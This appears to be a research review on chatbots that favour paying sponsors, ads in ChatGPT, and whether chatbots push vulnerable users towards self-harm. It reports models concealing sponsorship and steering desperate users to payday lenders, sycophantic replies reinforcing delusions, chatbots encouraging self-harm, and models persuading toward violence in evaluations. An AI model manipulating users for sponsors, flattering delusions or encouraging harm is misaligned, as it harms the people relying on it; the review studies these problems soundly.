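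In the other test, the user was short of money. For example, they could not pay the rent, needed insulin for a younger brother or had just gambled away their life savings. The sponsors were two payday lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Claude Opus 4.5 promoted them in at most 1% of replies. The other nine models in this test each did so in at least 60%.

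Here it is much harder to argue that the models were only doing as instructed, because the instruction applied only if a sponsor would benefit the user. A model could follow it fully without ever mentioning a payday lender.

### A replication, and trouble with the grading

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests on 12 models. Ten were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The other two were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the only OpenAI models from the original study that the researchers could still access.

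The general pattern was the same. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average and the OpenAI models 53%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to well-off customers. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the sponsored flight 10% to 15% of the time for a customer with $500 and about 90% of the time for a customer with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% made little difference.

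The exact rates agree less well. Only 3 of the 12 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original study. Maier and colleagues compare numbers on different scales when they emphasise a close match for GPT-3.5. Its general leaning towards the sponsored flight (α) was 0.81 in their analysis and 0.86 in the original. The 0.86 must be a probability, because the same column gives 1.00 for models that almost always chose the sponsored flight. The 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69%.

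Some of the disagreement may come from the grading. Both teams used an LLM to classify the replies, and Maier and colleagues found that this can go badly wrong without an error message. In their first attempt, they allowed the grader so little text that one model used it all on reasoning and never returned a classification, which made the sponsored rate appear to be 4.7%. Another mistake let the grader see the tested model's private reasoning. The grader found the word "sponsoring" there and marked the customer as aware of the sponsorship, so concealment appeared to be only 3%. A third mistake made the software save some models' answers as blanks.

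After these mistakes were fixed, the sponsored rate for the same 1,000 flight recommendations was still 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which of three LLMs graded them. The results varied even more for concealed sponsorship in the booking test, which one grader found in 5% of all replies and the other two found in about a third. Wu and colleagues' averages for concealment come from a single grader, so they are rough estimates.

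In the payday-loan test, Maier and colleagues searched the replies for keywords instead of using LLM graders. All 200 replies from the two OpenAI models contained one, as did 958 of 1,000 from the open-weight models. The keywords included the lenders' names and general phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned the user against payday loans would also count. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and estimated that fewer than 2% were miscounted, but 30 is too few to support such a low figure. A reply that lists SpeedyCash last, after a food bank and a payment plan, also counts the same as one that opens with it. Even so, the result is consistent with the original study's finding that most models will bring up a predatory lender when a sponsor asks and the user is desperate.

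### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tested how customers can protect themselves. They added a short request to the customer's message, asking the chatbot to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero in the two OpenAI models.

The table may not have caused the drop, because the request also told the chatbot to choose on price. Another version asked for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without mentioning a table. It worked almost as well, reducing sponsored recommendations to 2.4% in the open-weight models and 6.5% in the OpenAI ones. Nobody tested a table without the instruction to pick the cheapest flight.

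Telling the chatbot to ignore any instruction to favour sponsors also worked well, with rates of 3.7% and 1.5%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, and two of the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight about as often as before.

The customer's request affected GPT-4o more than an instruction from the website did. When Maier and colleagues kept the sponsorship instruction but added that the assistant should act only in the customer's interest, its rate fell from 45% to 26%. With the customer's request for a table, it fell to zero. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, even when instructed to act only for the customer. Adding a sentence to the system prompt may not be enough, so a company that promises to put customers first needs to check that its chatbot does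 so.

Asking for a table works for flights because flights differ mainly in price and the customer already knows they want one. But a person who can't pay the rent asks what to do rather than which lender is cheapest, and a neutral table of two payday lenders would still point them towards a payday loan. The table might leave out better options, such as asking the landlord for more time. Maier and colleagues tested their requests only on flights, and conclude that safety training is the only protection available against harmful sponsored products.

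The request also protects only people who think to make it. In the bookshop experiment, most customers noticed no bias when the chatbot was promoting sponsored books, so they would have had no reason to ask. Maier and colleagues propose teaching the technique in schools, and they expect price-comparison services to keep sponsored prices in check. Both would help a careful traveller more than someone who turns to a chatbot in a crisis.

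A customer also relies on the chatbot to fill in the table. These models had only a mild instruction to favour sponsors. With firmer instructions, a chatbot might leave out a competitor or choose columns that make the sponsor look good.

Neither study covers the leading companies' current models, and newer models are not reliably better. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the larger and more advanced Claude and Gemini models favoured customers more than earlier ones did, but the larger and more advanced Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models favoured them less. Models may also favour the seller more when the operator's instructions are more forceful. In the bookshop experiment, where models were told to persuade people, Claude Opus 4.5 sold sponsored books about as well as the other models.

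### How ads in ChatGPT work

These tests show what models do when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor, but they do not show that any company has given a public chatbot such an instruction. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads do not influence answers, that they are labelled and separate from the answer, and that advertisers cannot see users' conversations.

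ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October 2026 ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The number of advertisers had been 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. An OpenAI executive quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* said 20% of users show "commercial intent", which would be more than 200 million people.

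OpenAI chooses ads by matching them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations of its meaning, then uses them to look for matching ads. A language model also interprets the conversation and suggests candidate ads. The system then runs an auction (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). Ad selection runs separately from the system that writes the reply, so a failure in the advertising system does not delay the answer.

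If the separation works as OpenAI describes, an advertiser can't pay for ChatGPT to praise its product or criticise a competitor's, which rules out the tactics the bookshop chatbots used. But the advertising system still uses the conversation to choose ads. A user who explains in detail why they want to change jobs gives OpenAI far more information for matching ads than someone who types two words into a search engine.

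Even with separate software, OpenAI has an incentive to get people to use ChatGPT more and talk about things they might buy, because it then earns more from advertising. It could train future models in ways that encourage this without any advertiser influencing a particular answer. There is no evidence here that OpenAI has done so, and it says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

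Ads are also appearing in more places. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a test of picture ads shown while ChatGPT generates an image. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary of the announcement, says that these ads also carry labels and stay separate from the generated image.

### Talking to the advertiser's chatbot

Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors, are a bigger change. OpenAI announced a test of them in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September 2026. A month earlier, MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* had described a similar format, in which the agent would answer questions, suggest products and collect potential customers' contact details.

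The Korean news site iNews24 reports that OpenAI is testing conversational ads in ChatGPT with only some American advertisers (최, 2026, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*). Users can ask about a product's specifications or how to use it, and then go to the company's website. The ad conversation is clearly labelled as advertising, and OpenAI keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers and from the user's earlier chat.

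An ordinary ad in ChatGPT is a short message from the advertiser, separate from ChatGPT's answer, whereas a Sponsored Agent can adapt its sales pitch to whatever the customer asks. The promise that ads do not influence answers still holds in a narrow sense, because the agent's replies don't count as ChatGPT's answers. But users may not keep the two apart, since both conversations take place inside ChatGPT.

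### Health, money, distress and children

When the test began in February, OpenAI said it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or users it predicted were under 18. It also said ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

The examples did not include finance, although many financial products are regulated, so the published wording left unclear whether a lender could advertise to someone who had just told ChatGPT that they could not pay the rent. Almost every model that Wu and colleagues tested promoted a payday loan in this situation.

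The restriction also depended on the subject of the conversation rather than the kind of product. WeightWatchers and a wellness brand called Dose both advertise in ChatGPT, according to the October announcement. A weight-loss ad beside a conversation about recipes could be harmless, or it could be very unwelcome if the user has an eating disorder they haven't mentioned.

OpenAI described these as rules for the test and said it would expand as its safeguards improved, so they may have changed since February. The October announcement refers more generally to checks that help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable, sensitive or otherwise unsuitable conversations.

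Such checks depend on software recognising a child or a person in distress from what they type. The February announcement doesn't say how often the software fails. Some people in distress will also send messages that look harmless. The man who lost his job, for example, might just ask for a cheap flight to anywhere. OpenAI also matches ads to past chats. Those chats could help it recognise that he is in distress, but it could equally use what he confided in them to choose which ads to show him.

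In October, OpenAI also said it was preparing trials with two advertising measurement companies, DoubleVerify and IAS, to assess "brand suitability", meaning whether an ad appears beside content that suits the advertiser. These checks might keep some ads away from distressing conversations, but their purpose is to protect the advertiser's reputation.

### The case for advertising

The best argument for ads is that they help pay for a service that many people could not otherwise afford. OpenAI shows them only to users of its free version and its cheapest subscription, Go. People who dislike ads can pay for a more expensive plan, or turn them off in the free version and accept fewer messages per day. Without ads, the company might have to limit free use more strictly, which would mostly affect people who can't pay.

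*A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year on 31 August. OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users, so that is less than a dollar per user per year. Ads can't have been paying for much of the free service at that point, although revenue was growing fast.

Advertising can also help people find things they want. A small company with a good product may never appear in a chatbot's answer, because the model learned mostly about famous brands. Zac and Gal gave this as the reason their shoppers spent more with chatbots than with Amazon's search. An ad could show the customer a cheaper or more suitable product.

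OpenAI's figures offer some support for this. One measurement company found that 93% of the people who reached Portland Leather's website through ChatGPT ads were new visitors. Another found that 67% of the extra purchases the ads generated for Dose came from new customers. These companies sell their services to advertisers, and OpenAI chose which results to publish. The figures also show only that the ads reached new people, not whether buyers were glad they made the purchase.

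In March 2026, OpenAI reported that users rarely dismissed ads and that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is encouraging, but users may not bother to dismiss ads they have learned to ignore. Trust is also a poor test of whether advice is fair, since people who don't notice a bias have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

Companies have a commercial reason to be careful about favouring sellers who pay. Wu and colleagues point out that a platform depends on its users' good experience, and people who keep getting bad recommendations may leave. This pressure is stronger for flights, where customers can discover that they overpaid, than for products whose quality is hard to judge even after buying them.

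### What other companies do

Google, which has long sold search ads, put ads in its AI products before OpenAI did. Maier and colleagues write that it extended advertising to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results, on desktop in May 2025. It added eleven more countries by December. These summaries answer a single search, so their reader has usually revealed less than someone in a long conversation with ChatGPT.

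Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, experimented with ads but reportedly decided in early 2026 to phase them out after feedback that they could erode users' trust. Anthropic has also chosen not to put ads in Claude. Users of either product who suspect that someone has paid for a recommendation will value the answer less.

Avoiding ads removes one conflict of interest but leaves others. A company that depends on subscriptions still benefits if users grow attached to its chatbot and keep paying. Other businesses can also use the model behind an ad-free chatbot to sell things. Wu and colleagues tested Claude as the assistant of an imaginary booking website, and a real website could give it the same instruction. Anthropic's decision about ads in its own product would not protect that website's customers, although the model's training might.

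### Which experiments resemble these products?

An ordinary ChatGPT ad most resembles the placement-only chatbot in the bookshop experiment, which raised sponsored choices only modestly. The much larger effects of persuasion do not apply to these ads if OpenAI keeps them out of ChatGPT's answers. The ads might have a weaker effect than the experiment's placements because they appear outside the answer and carry a label, or a stronger one because OpenAI matches them to the user's interests.

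Sponsored Agents are closer to the labelled persuasion version of the bookshop experiment, in which more than half of customers chose a sponsored book despite the warning. But people who open a Sponsored Agent have clicked on a particular company's ad, so they are probably already interested and more aware that the agent serves that company. The bookshop chatbot seemed to be helping customers choose from the whole catalogue, and it used that role to disparage the other books. An agent that discusses only its sponsor's products has less opportunity to do that. Nobody has published an experiment on Sponsored Agents, and a fair one would need to test whether people trust the agent more because they found it inside ChatGPT.

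The setup in the flight tests is most like that of the assistants that shops and travel websites run themselves, such as those of Amazon, Expedia and Booking.com. Each company is the operator, recommends products on its own platform and can earn more from some sales than from others. Customers cannot tell whether the system prompt mentions sponsors. Researchers could still test such an assistant by asking it the same question many times and checking how often it recommends a product that costs more and offers nothing extra.

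## Can a chatbot push a person towards self-harm?

Chatbots have sometimes encouraged self-harm when talking to people who were thinking about suicide, and researchers have found such replies in real chat logs. It is much harder to tell whether a reply made anyone more likely to act, or whether chatbots cause more self-harm than they prevent. In the United States, anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and many other countries have similar crisis lines.

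Researchers can't ethically give distressed people a chatbot that feeds their despair to test whether it leads to self-harm. They could safely test milder effects, such as a change in mood, on people who are well, but that would reveal little about people who are already at risk.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Chat logs show what a chatbot wrote, but most logs available to researchers come from people who already believe a chatbot harmed them. Surveys reach more people but rely on their memories. Clinicians' case reports include a professional's judgement, but they mention a chatbot only if the patient brings it up or the clinician asks. Company usage data covers hundreds of millions of people but not what they do after closing the app. Researchers can also test models on simulated users, as in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which drew on reported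 cases of harm. These tests show what a model writes but not how its reply would affect a real person.

### Chat logs and reports from people who were harmed

The most detailed study of harmful conversations is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The team, based mainly at Stanford University, obtained logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

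The researchers found these people through a survey, press coverage, word of mouth and a support group called the Human Line Project. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, which are beliefs that a person keeps despite clear evidence against them. The study can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users, because everyone in it had them.

An LLM searched the logs for messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and two researchers checked the 81 messages it flagged and confirmed 69. After these messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's painful feelings 66.2% of the time, and it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time, which is about seven cases. These categories overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

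An LLM also classified the chatbot's replies. It agreed with the researchers on 78% of a test sample covering all kinds of messages, so a few errors could change the 9.9% considerably. But the researchers also reviewed the transcripts, and there is little doubt that harmful replies occurred.

The 9.9% doesn't apply to chatbot users in general, because someone whom a chatbot had talked out of self-harm would have had no reason to join this study. One of the 19 people died by suicide, and it's impossible to tell from the log whether that person would have lived without the chatbot.

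A larger collection of reports has similar limits. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts that people had submitted through the Human Line Project's website. Users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Eleven accounts mentioned suicidal thoughts and four described a death by suicide. The form didn't cover every outcome systematically, so some people may have had suicidal thoughts without reporting them.

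Morrin and colleagues could not verify the accounts, and they say the accounts do not show how common such harm is or what caused it. Both studies recruited through the same support group, so some people may appear in both. This makes the studies' agreement weaker confirmation than if the samples were independent.

Clinical evidence is more limited. Moore and colleagues cite Olsen and colleagues, who reviewed a large set of psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. These patients at least came to attention through ordinary care rather than by volunteering for a study of harm.

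### Agreeing that things are hopeless

Researchers and clinicians have proposed several ways a chatbot might contribute to self-harm. The simplest is sycophancy, where the chatbot agrees with someone who writes that nothing will ever get better.

OpenAI has acknowledged a version of this problem. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the model had unintentionally been validating doubts, fuelling anger and reinforcing negative emotions, and lists mental health among the resulting safety concerns. This is good evidence that training can produce the behaviour without anyone planning it.

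The effect on suicidal people is less certain. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice made people more convinced they were right in a personal dispute. Such advice might also make a hopeless person more convinced that their situation is hopeless, but nobody has measured this, and despair is very different from annoyance with a friend.

A chatbot can acknowledge someone's pain without agreeing that they have no future. Moore and colleagues note that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, and that understanding the feelings behind those thoughts can be useful. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever someone mentioned despair might leave that person feeling worse.

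### Drawing a person away from others

A chatbot can isolate someone by discouraging them from seeking help, as the companion character did with the man who wanted to tell his sister. Even if none of its replies are bad, it can isolate someone if talking to it gradually replaces talking to people.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her parents, her best friend or her therapist. If talking to the chatbot replaced a conversation with one of them, she may have lost a chance to get help. But she might otherwise have told nobody. A single case cannot show which would have happened, even with a complete log.

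Isolation appeared in 56.8% of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied. The figure was about 84% in accounts from relatives and others, compared with 31% in accounts from users. The form for relatives included a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from other people, which probably raised their figure. Relatives may also notice a withdrawal that the person doesn't recognise, or blame the chatbot for one that began earlier.

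Many people turn to chatbots because they already find it hard to confide in anyone. In Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues' *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), 202 adults with recent mental health concerns described using AI for emotional support, most commonly because they did not want to burden other people. Most were receiving clinical care, so a lack of access to therapy doesn't fully explain their chatbot use.

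Some experimental evidence supports the first step in this pathway. In the 28-day study that Shi and Fang cite, daily personal conversations with an AI reduced people's preference for seeking support from other people. The study did not measure self-harm. A small change in preference may matter little to someone with close friends, but it could matter more to someone who has only one person to call.

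### Reinforcing delusions

The evidence that chatbots go along with delusions is much better. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, such as those telling users that their ideas had great historical significance. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages.

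After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. Such messages may keep people talking, or they may tend to appear when someone is already deeply involved.

Morrin and colleagues identified delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common delusion was that the AI was conscious. The raters, who had clinical experience, agreed only moderately on whether an account described a delusion, because many accounts were too short to show how firmly the person held the belief.

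It is less clear whether chatbots create delusions or mainly strengthen ones already developing. The raters coded a suspected first episode of mental illness in 44.9% of the accounts. But this was one of the items they agreed on least, and more than half of the people who wrote about themselves already had a psychiatric diagnosis.

Most of the reported harms began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its sycophantic update and ChatGPT gained the ability to remember other conversations. Morrin and colleagues point out that growing use of chatbots could also explain the pattern. So could the timing of the survey, which opened in August 2025 and was likely to attract people with recent experiences.

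*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether sycophancy causes delusional spirals. An "ideal Bayesian" is an imaginary person who updates their beliefs correctly as new evidence arrives. The worry is that someone voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the person treats its agreement as new evidence, so they voice the suspicion more confidently and get more agreement. By varying how sycophantic the simulated chatbot is, the model can show that sycophancy is enough to cause a spiral under its assumptions, but not how often this happens to real people.

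The link between delusions and self-harm is also poorly measured. A delusion can terrify someone, make them lose a job or end a relationship, and any of these could lead to suicidal thoughts. But the two collections of harmed users include few suicidal crises and no comparison group, so they can't show how much reinforcing a delusion raises the risk of self-harm.

### Role-play and dangerous information

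In role-play, a user and a chatbot write a story together, often in character. This can be dangerous when one of them stops treating the story as fiction. For example, a person might express real despair through a character, and the chatbot might continue the story when it should step out of it. The person might also come to believe what the chatbot's character tells them.

One person studied by Moore and colleagues showed the second kind of drift. They began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character. This is only one case, and it involves a belief rather than self-harm. The researchers also had trouble getting their LLM to distinguish role-play from sincere statements. A chatbot probably has the same difficulty during a conversation, when it has less time to tell them apart.

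Character.AI, a companion app on which users talk to fictional characters, has announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18. The restriction may be a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that such role-play causes self-harm.

A chatbot could also give someone information that makes self-harm easier. Moore and colleagues' 9.9% figure combines practical help with encouragement, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots gave dangerous information. Even a complete count wouldn't show whether the person could have found the same information elsewhere, or whether they would have kept looking. Still, it is easy to explain how such information could matter, because one answer at the wrong moment might be enough, even if the chatbot's earlier replies were kind and sensible.

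### When a third party asks a chatbot to do harm

A bully or an abusive former partner could use a chatbot to push someone towards self-harm. This would work only if the chatbot complied with the request and its messages influenced the victim.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has tested whether models will try to talk people into harmful things, though not into self-harm. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which covers 600 statements ranging from harmless opinions to serious crimes. Each test instructs a model to persuade a user of one statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out strongly disagreeing, and also judges whether each of the model's replies tries to persuade.

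The 100 most harmful statements fall into five groups: physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors and torture. None concerns suicide or self-harm, so the results provide no rate for self-harm. A model that refuses to promote violence against others might still fail to protect someone from hurting themselves.

GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated user on more than half of these harmful statements. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on around 30%, while OpenAI's o3 and a few other models almost always refused. When Kowal and colleagues varied which models played the user and the judge, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 56% to 74%.

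The researchers also asked GPT-4o directly for help with the same harmful acts, and it refused every time. Training a model to refuse to help with a crime evidently doesn't guarantee that it will refuse to talk someone else into committing one. When the researchers retrained GPT-4o to weaken its safeguards, it almost never refused to try to persuade people to commit the harmful acts.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that, among newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on almost none of the harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro did so on almost all of them, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), FAR.AI had already told Google about its earlier findings, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more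 than 50 percentage points less willing to comply.

Gemini 3 Pro's result also depended on the prompt and the reasoning setting. The researchers had told the model that it was taking part in a research study and should persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, it still attempted persuasion on 75% of the harmful statements. The rate was about 25% with reasoning set to high and about 90% with it set to low. Reasoning effort made no such difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

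These tests show that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour, and that a new release can bring it back. They don't measure whether the persuasion would succeed, because no real person took part. The tested models also had explicit instructions to do harm, so the results reveal little about what happens when someone in distress talks to an ordinary chatbot.

### How many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide?

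OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

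ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% meant about 1.2 million people, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new percentage. At 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people, and today's 1.2 billion weekly users would make it 1.8 million. The percentage may have changed, though, as the models and the people using them changed.

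The percentage is uncertain too. OpenAI warns that when something is very rare, even a highly accurate detector can flag more false cases than real ones. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 users express suicidal intent. A detector might catch 9 of them and wrongly flag only 1 in 1,000 of the rest, which is about 10 people. It would then flag about 19 people, or 0.19% of users, more than half of them wrongly. The detector can also miss people who describe their intentions indirectly.

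These numbers are useful for planning because they suggest that people in crisis use ChatGPT all the time, so a failure in a small percentage of those conversations could still affect thousands of people a week. But they include people who brought suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT for any reason, so they don't show whether ChatGPT made these users worse, made them better or had no effect. The estimate could even rise because people felt more able to be honest, which might be a good thing.

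To look for a harmful effect, researchers would need a comparable figure for similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or for the same people before they started. OpenAI has no complete early record. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company did not originally search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### Evidence that chatbots help

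Some people credit a chatbot with saving their lives. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% (about 30 people) said that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

The students' accounts deserve the same care as accounts of harm and have the same weaknesses. The students were existing users, who probably liked the app more than those who had given it up. Suicidal crises often pass, so some might have recovered anyway. People who died also can't report in a survey whether the chatbot made things worse. On the other hand, when a conversation with a chatbot gets someone through a crisis, their family may never hear about it, and no court or newspaper will examine the log.

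Varadarajan and colleagues found that people with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported benefits, but those with suicidal thoughts described more replies that facilitated harm, and more reliance. This doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot treats suicidal people worse, because someone who talks about suicide gives it more opportunities to respond badly than someone who talks about exam stress.

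Trials of therapy chatbots provide better evidence of cause and effect. Moore and colleagues describe a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts fine-tuned for mental health treatment, in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms fell significantly more among people who used it than among people on a waiting list.

The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot. People who get immediate treatment may improve partly because they expect to, while people on a waiting list may feel discouraged. Varadarajan and colleagues note that such trials also tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions. The trials test specialised systems under supervision, so a good result for Therabot can't establish that a general chatbot or companion app is safe during a suicidal crisis. The result does count against the idea that talking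 to an LLM about mental distress is harmful in itself.

The effect of using a chatbot also depends on what help the person would get without it. Nearly half of American adults with a mental illness received no treatment in 2024, according to figures cited by Varadarajan and colleagues. A mediocre chatbot might be better than nothing for one of these people, but someone who would otherwise have called a friend might be worse off using it.

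Population figures show no obvious surge in suicides since chatbots appeared. The American suicide rate rose 37% between 2000 and 2018, before modern chatbots existed, and has stayed near its record high since then. A very large increase caused by chatbots would probably be visible by now, but a smaller effect in either direction could easily be hidden. In a country with 50,000 suicides a year, 500 deaths caused or prevented would shift the total by only 1%, and changes in the economy, drug use or access to care could cancel that out.

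### Why users and non-users are hard to compare

Suppose a survey finds more suicide attempts among people who confide in chatbots than among people who don't. The chatbots could be responsible, but the difference could also arise because people who are already at risk are more likely to confide in a chatbot. This second explanation is called confounding.

Comparing suicide attempts among people who do and don't confide in chatbots can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 people are at high risk, and that 2% of them will attempt suicide this year, compared with 0.1% of the other 90,000. Chatbots have no effect on anyone, so these rates are the same whether or not people confide in one. But 40% of the high-risk people do, compared with 10% of the rest. As a result, about 0.68% of the people who confide in a chatbot will attempt suicide, compared with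 0.23% of those who don't.

| | People | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confide in a chatbot | 13,000 | 89 | 0.68% |
| Don't confide in a chatbot | 87,000 | 201 | 0.23% |

The people who confide in a chatbot have about three times the rate of attempts of those who don't, even though the chatbot had no effect. If the researchers compared high-risk people only with other high-risk people, the difference would disappear.

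Real risk is much harder to measure than in this example. One likely confounder is the feeling of being a burden. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, not wanting to be a burden was the most common reason for turning to AI, and the interpersonal theory of suicide holds that feeling like a burden contributes to the desire to die. The same feeling could therefore increase both chatbot use and suicidal thoughts. A study that recorded only age, sex and diagnosis would not account for it.

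Timing is another problem, as in studies of loneliness, because heavy use could be an early sign of a crisis rather than its cause. Confounding can also hide harm. People who seek help of any kind may be more motivated to recover than equally distressed people who don't, which would make a chatbot look safer than it is.

### What a sound study would need

In a cohort study, researchers would recruit a large group before anyone reached a crisis and measure their suicidal thoughts, loneliness, sense of being a burden, diagnoses and treatment. They would then record chatbot use from logs and repeat the measurements every week or two, to see whether changes in use came before or after changes in distress. They would use hospital records and death registers to find out what happened to people who stopped answering.

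Such a study would have to be large. If 0.5% of people attempted suicide in a year, researchers would need about 15,600 users and as many non-users for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in risk. To detect the same increase in suicide deaths, at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, they would need about 780,000 people in each group. These calculations use the conventional 5% significance threshold and assume no confounding, so a real study would need even more people. Recruiting people already at high risk would reduce the number, though the researchers would also have to help anyone in danger.

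A case-control study needs fewer people. Researchers would start with people who had attempted or died by suicide, and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of people who had not. The comparison group must be at similar risk, so patients from the same clinics who had suicidal thoughts but made no attempt would be more suitable than members of the general public.

Memory could easily distort the results. A grieving family has a strong reason to search a phone for an explanation, while the families of people who are well have no such reason. Researchers would have to collect logs in the same way for both groups, and the people coding the logs shouldn't know who had attempted suicide. They would also have to record what the chatbot wrote, because counting only hours of use would group people who got good advice with people who were encouraged to self-harm.

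Moore and colleagues recommend that companies give independent researchers anonymised data on harmful and borderline conversations. This would help, but the data would also need to include ordinary conversations by similar people as a comparison group.

It may also be ethical to run an experiment when a company has developed a version that it has good reason to think is safer. The company could release the new version to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, then compare the groups' rates of self-harm before everyone has it. Nobody would get a chatbot worse than the one already in use. The company would have to link consenting users' accounts to their health records, because it can't tell from the chat log alone why someone stopped writing.

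## How do chatbots respond to users at risk, and do the safeguards work?

Leading chatbots usually reply with sympathy and a crisis line when a user says outright that they are suicidal. They are much less reliable when the user mentions distress only in passing, and companion apps often make things worse in simulated crises. Companies have added safeguards since 2025, including alerts to parents and friends, but outside testers have found that some of these safeguards rarely activate.

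### From a message to an alert

ChatGPT is a useful example because OpenAI has published a lot about its safeguards. Suppose the man who lost his job tells ChatGPT, instead of his companion character, that he has thought about hurting himself.

How an OpenAI chatbot responds to a user at risk depends first on its training. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and direct them to help, such as the 988 line in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. A model learns this from examples, so it may fail when someone expresses despair indirectly. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a test in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit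 expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

ChatGPT uses separate programs called classifiers to estimate whether text is dangerous. It blocks replies that a classifier flags as breaking the safety rules. OpenAI admits that some content got through because the classifier underestimated how serious it was. A more sensitive classifier would catch more of this content, but it would also flag more conversations with people who are joking, grieving or writing a novel.

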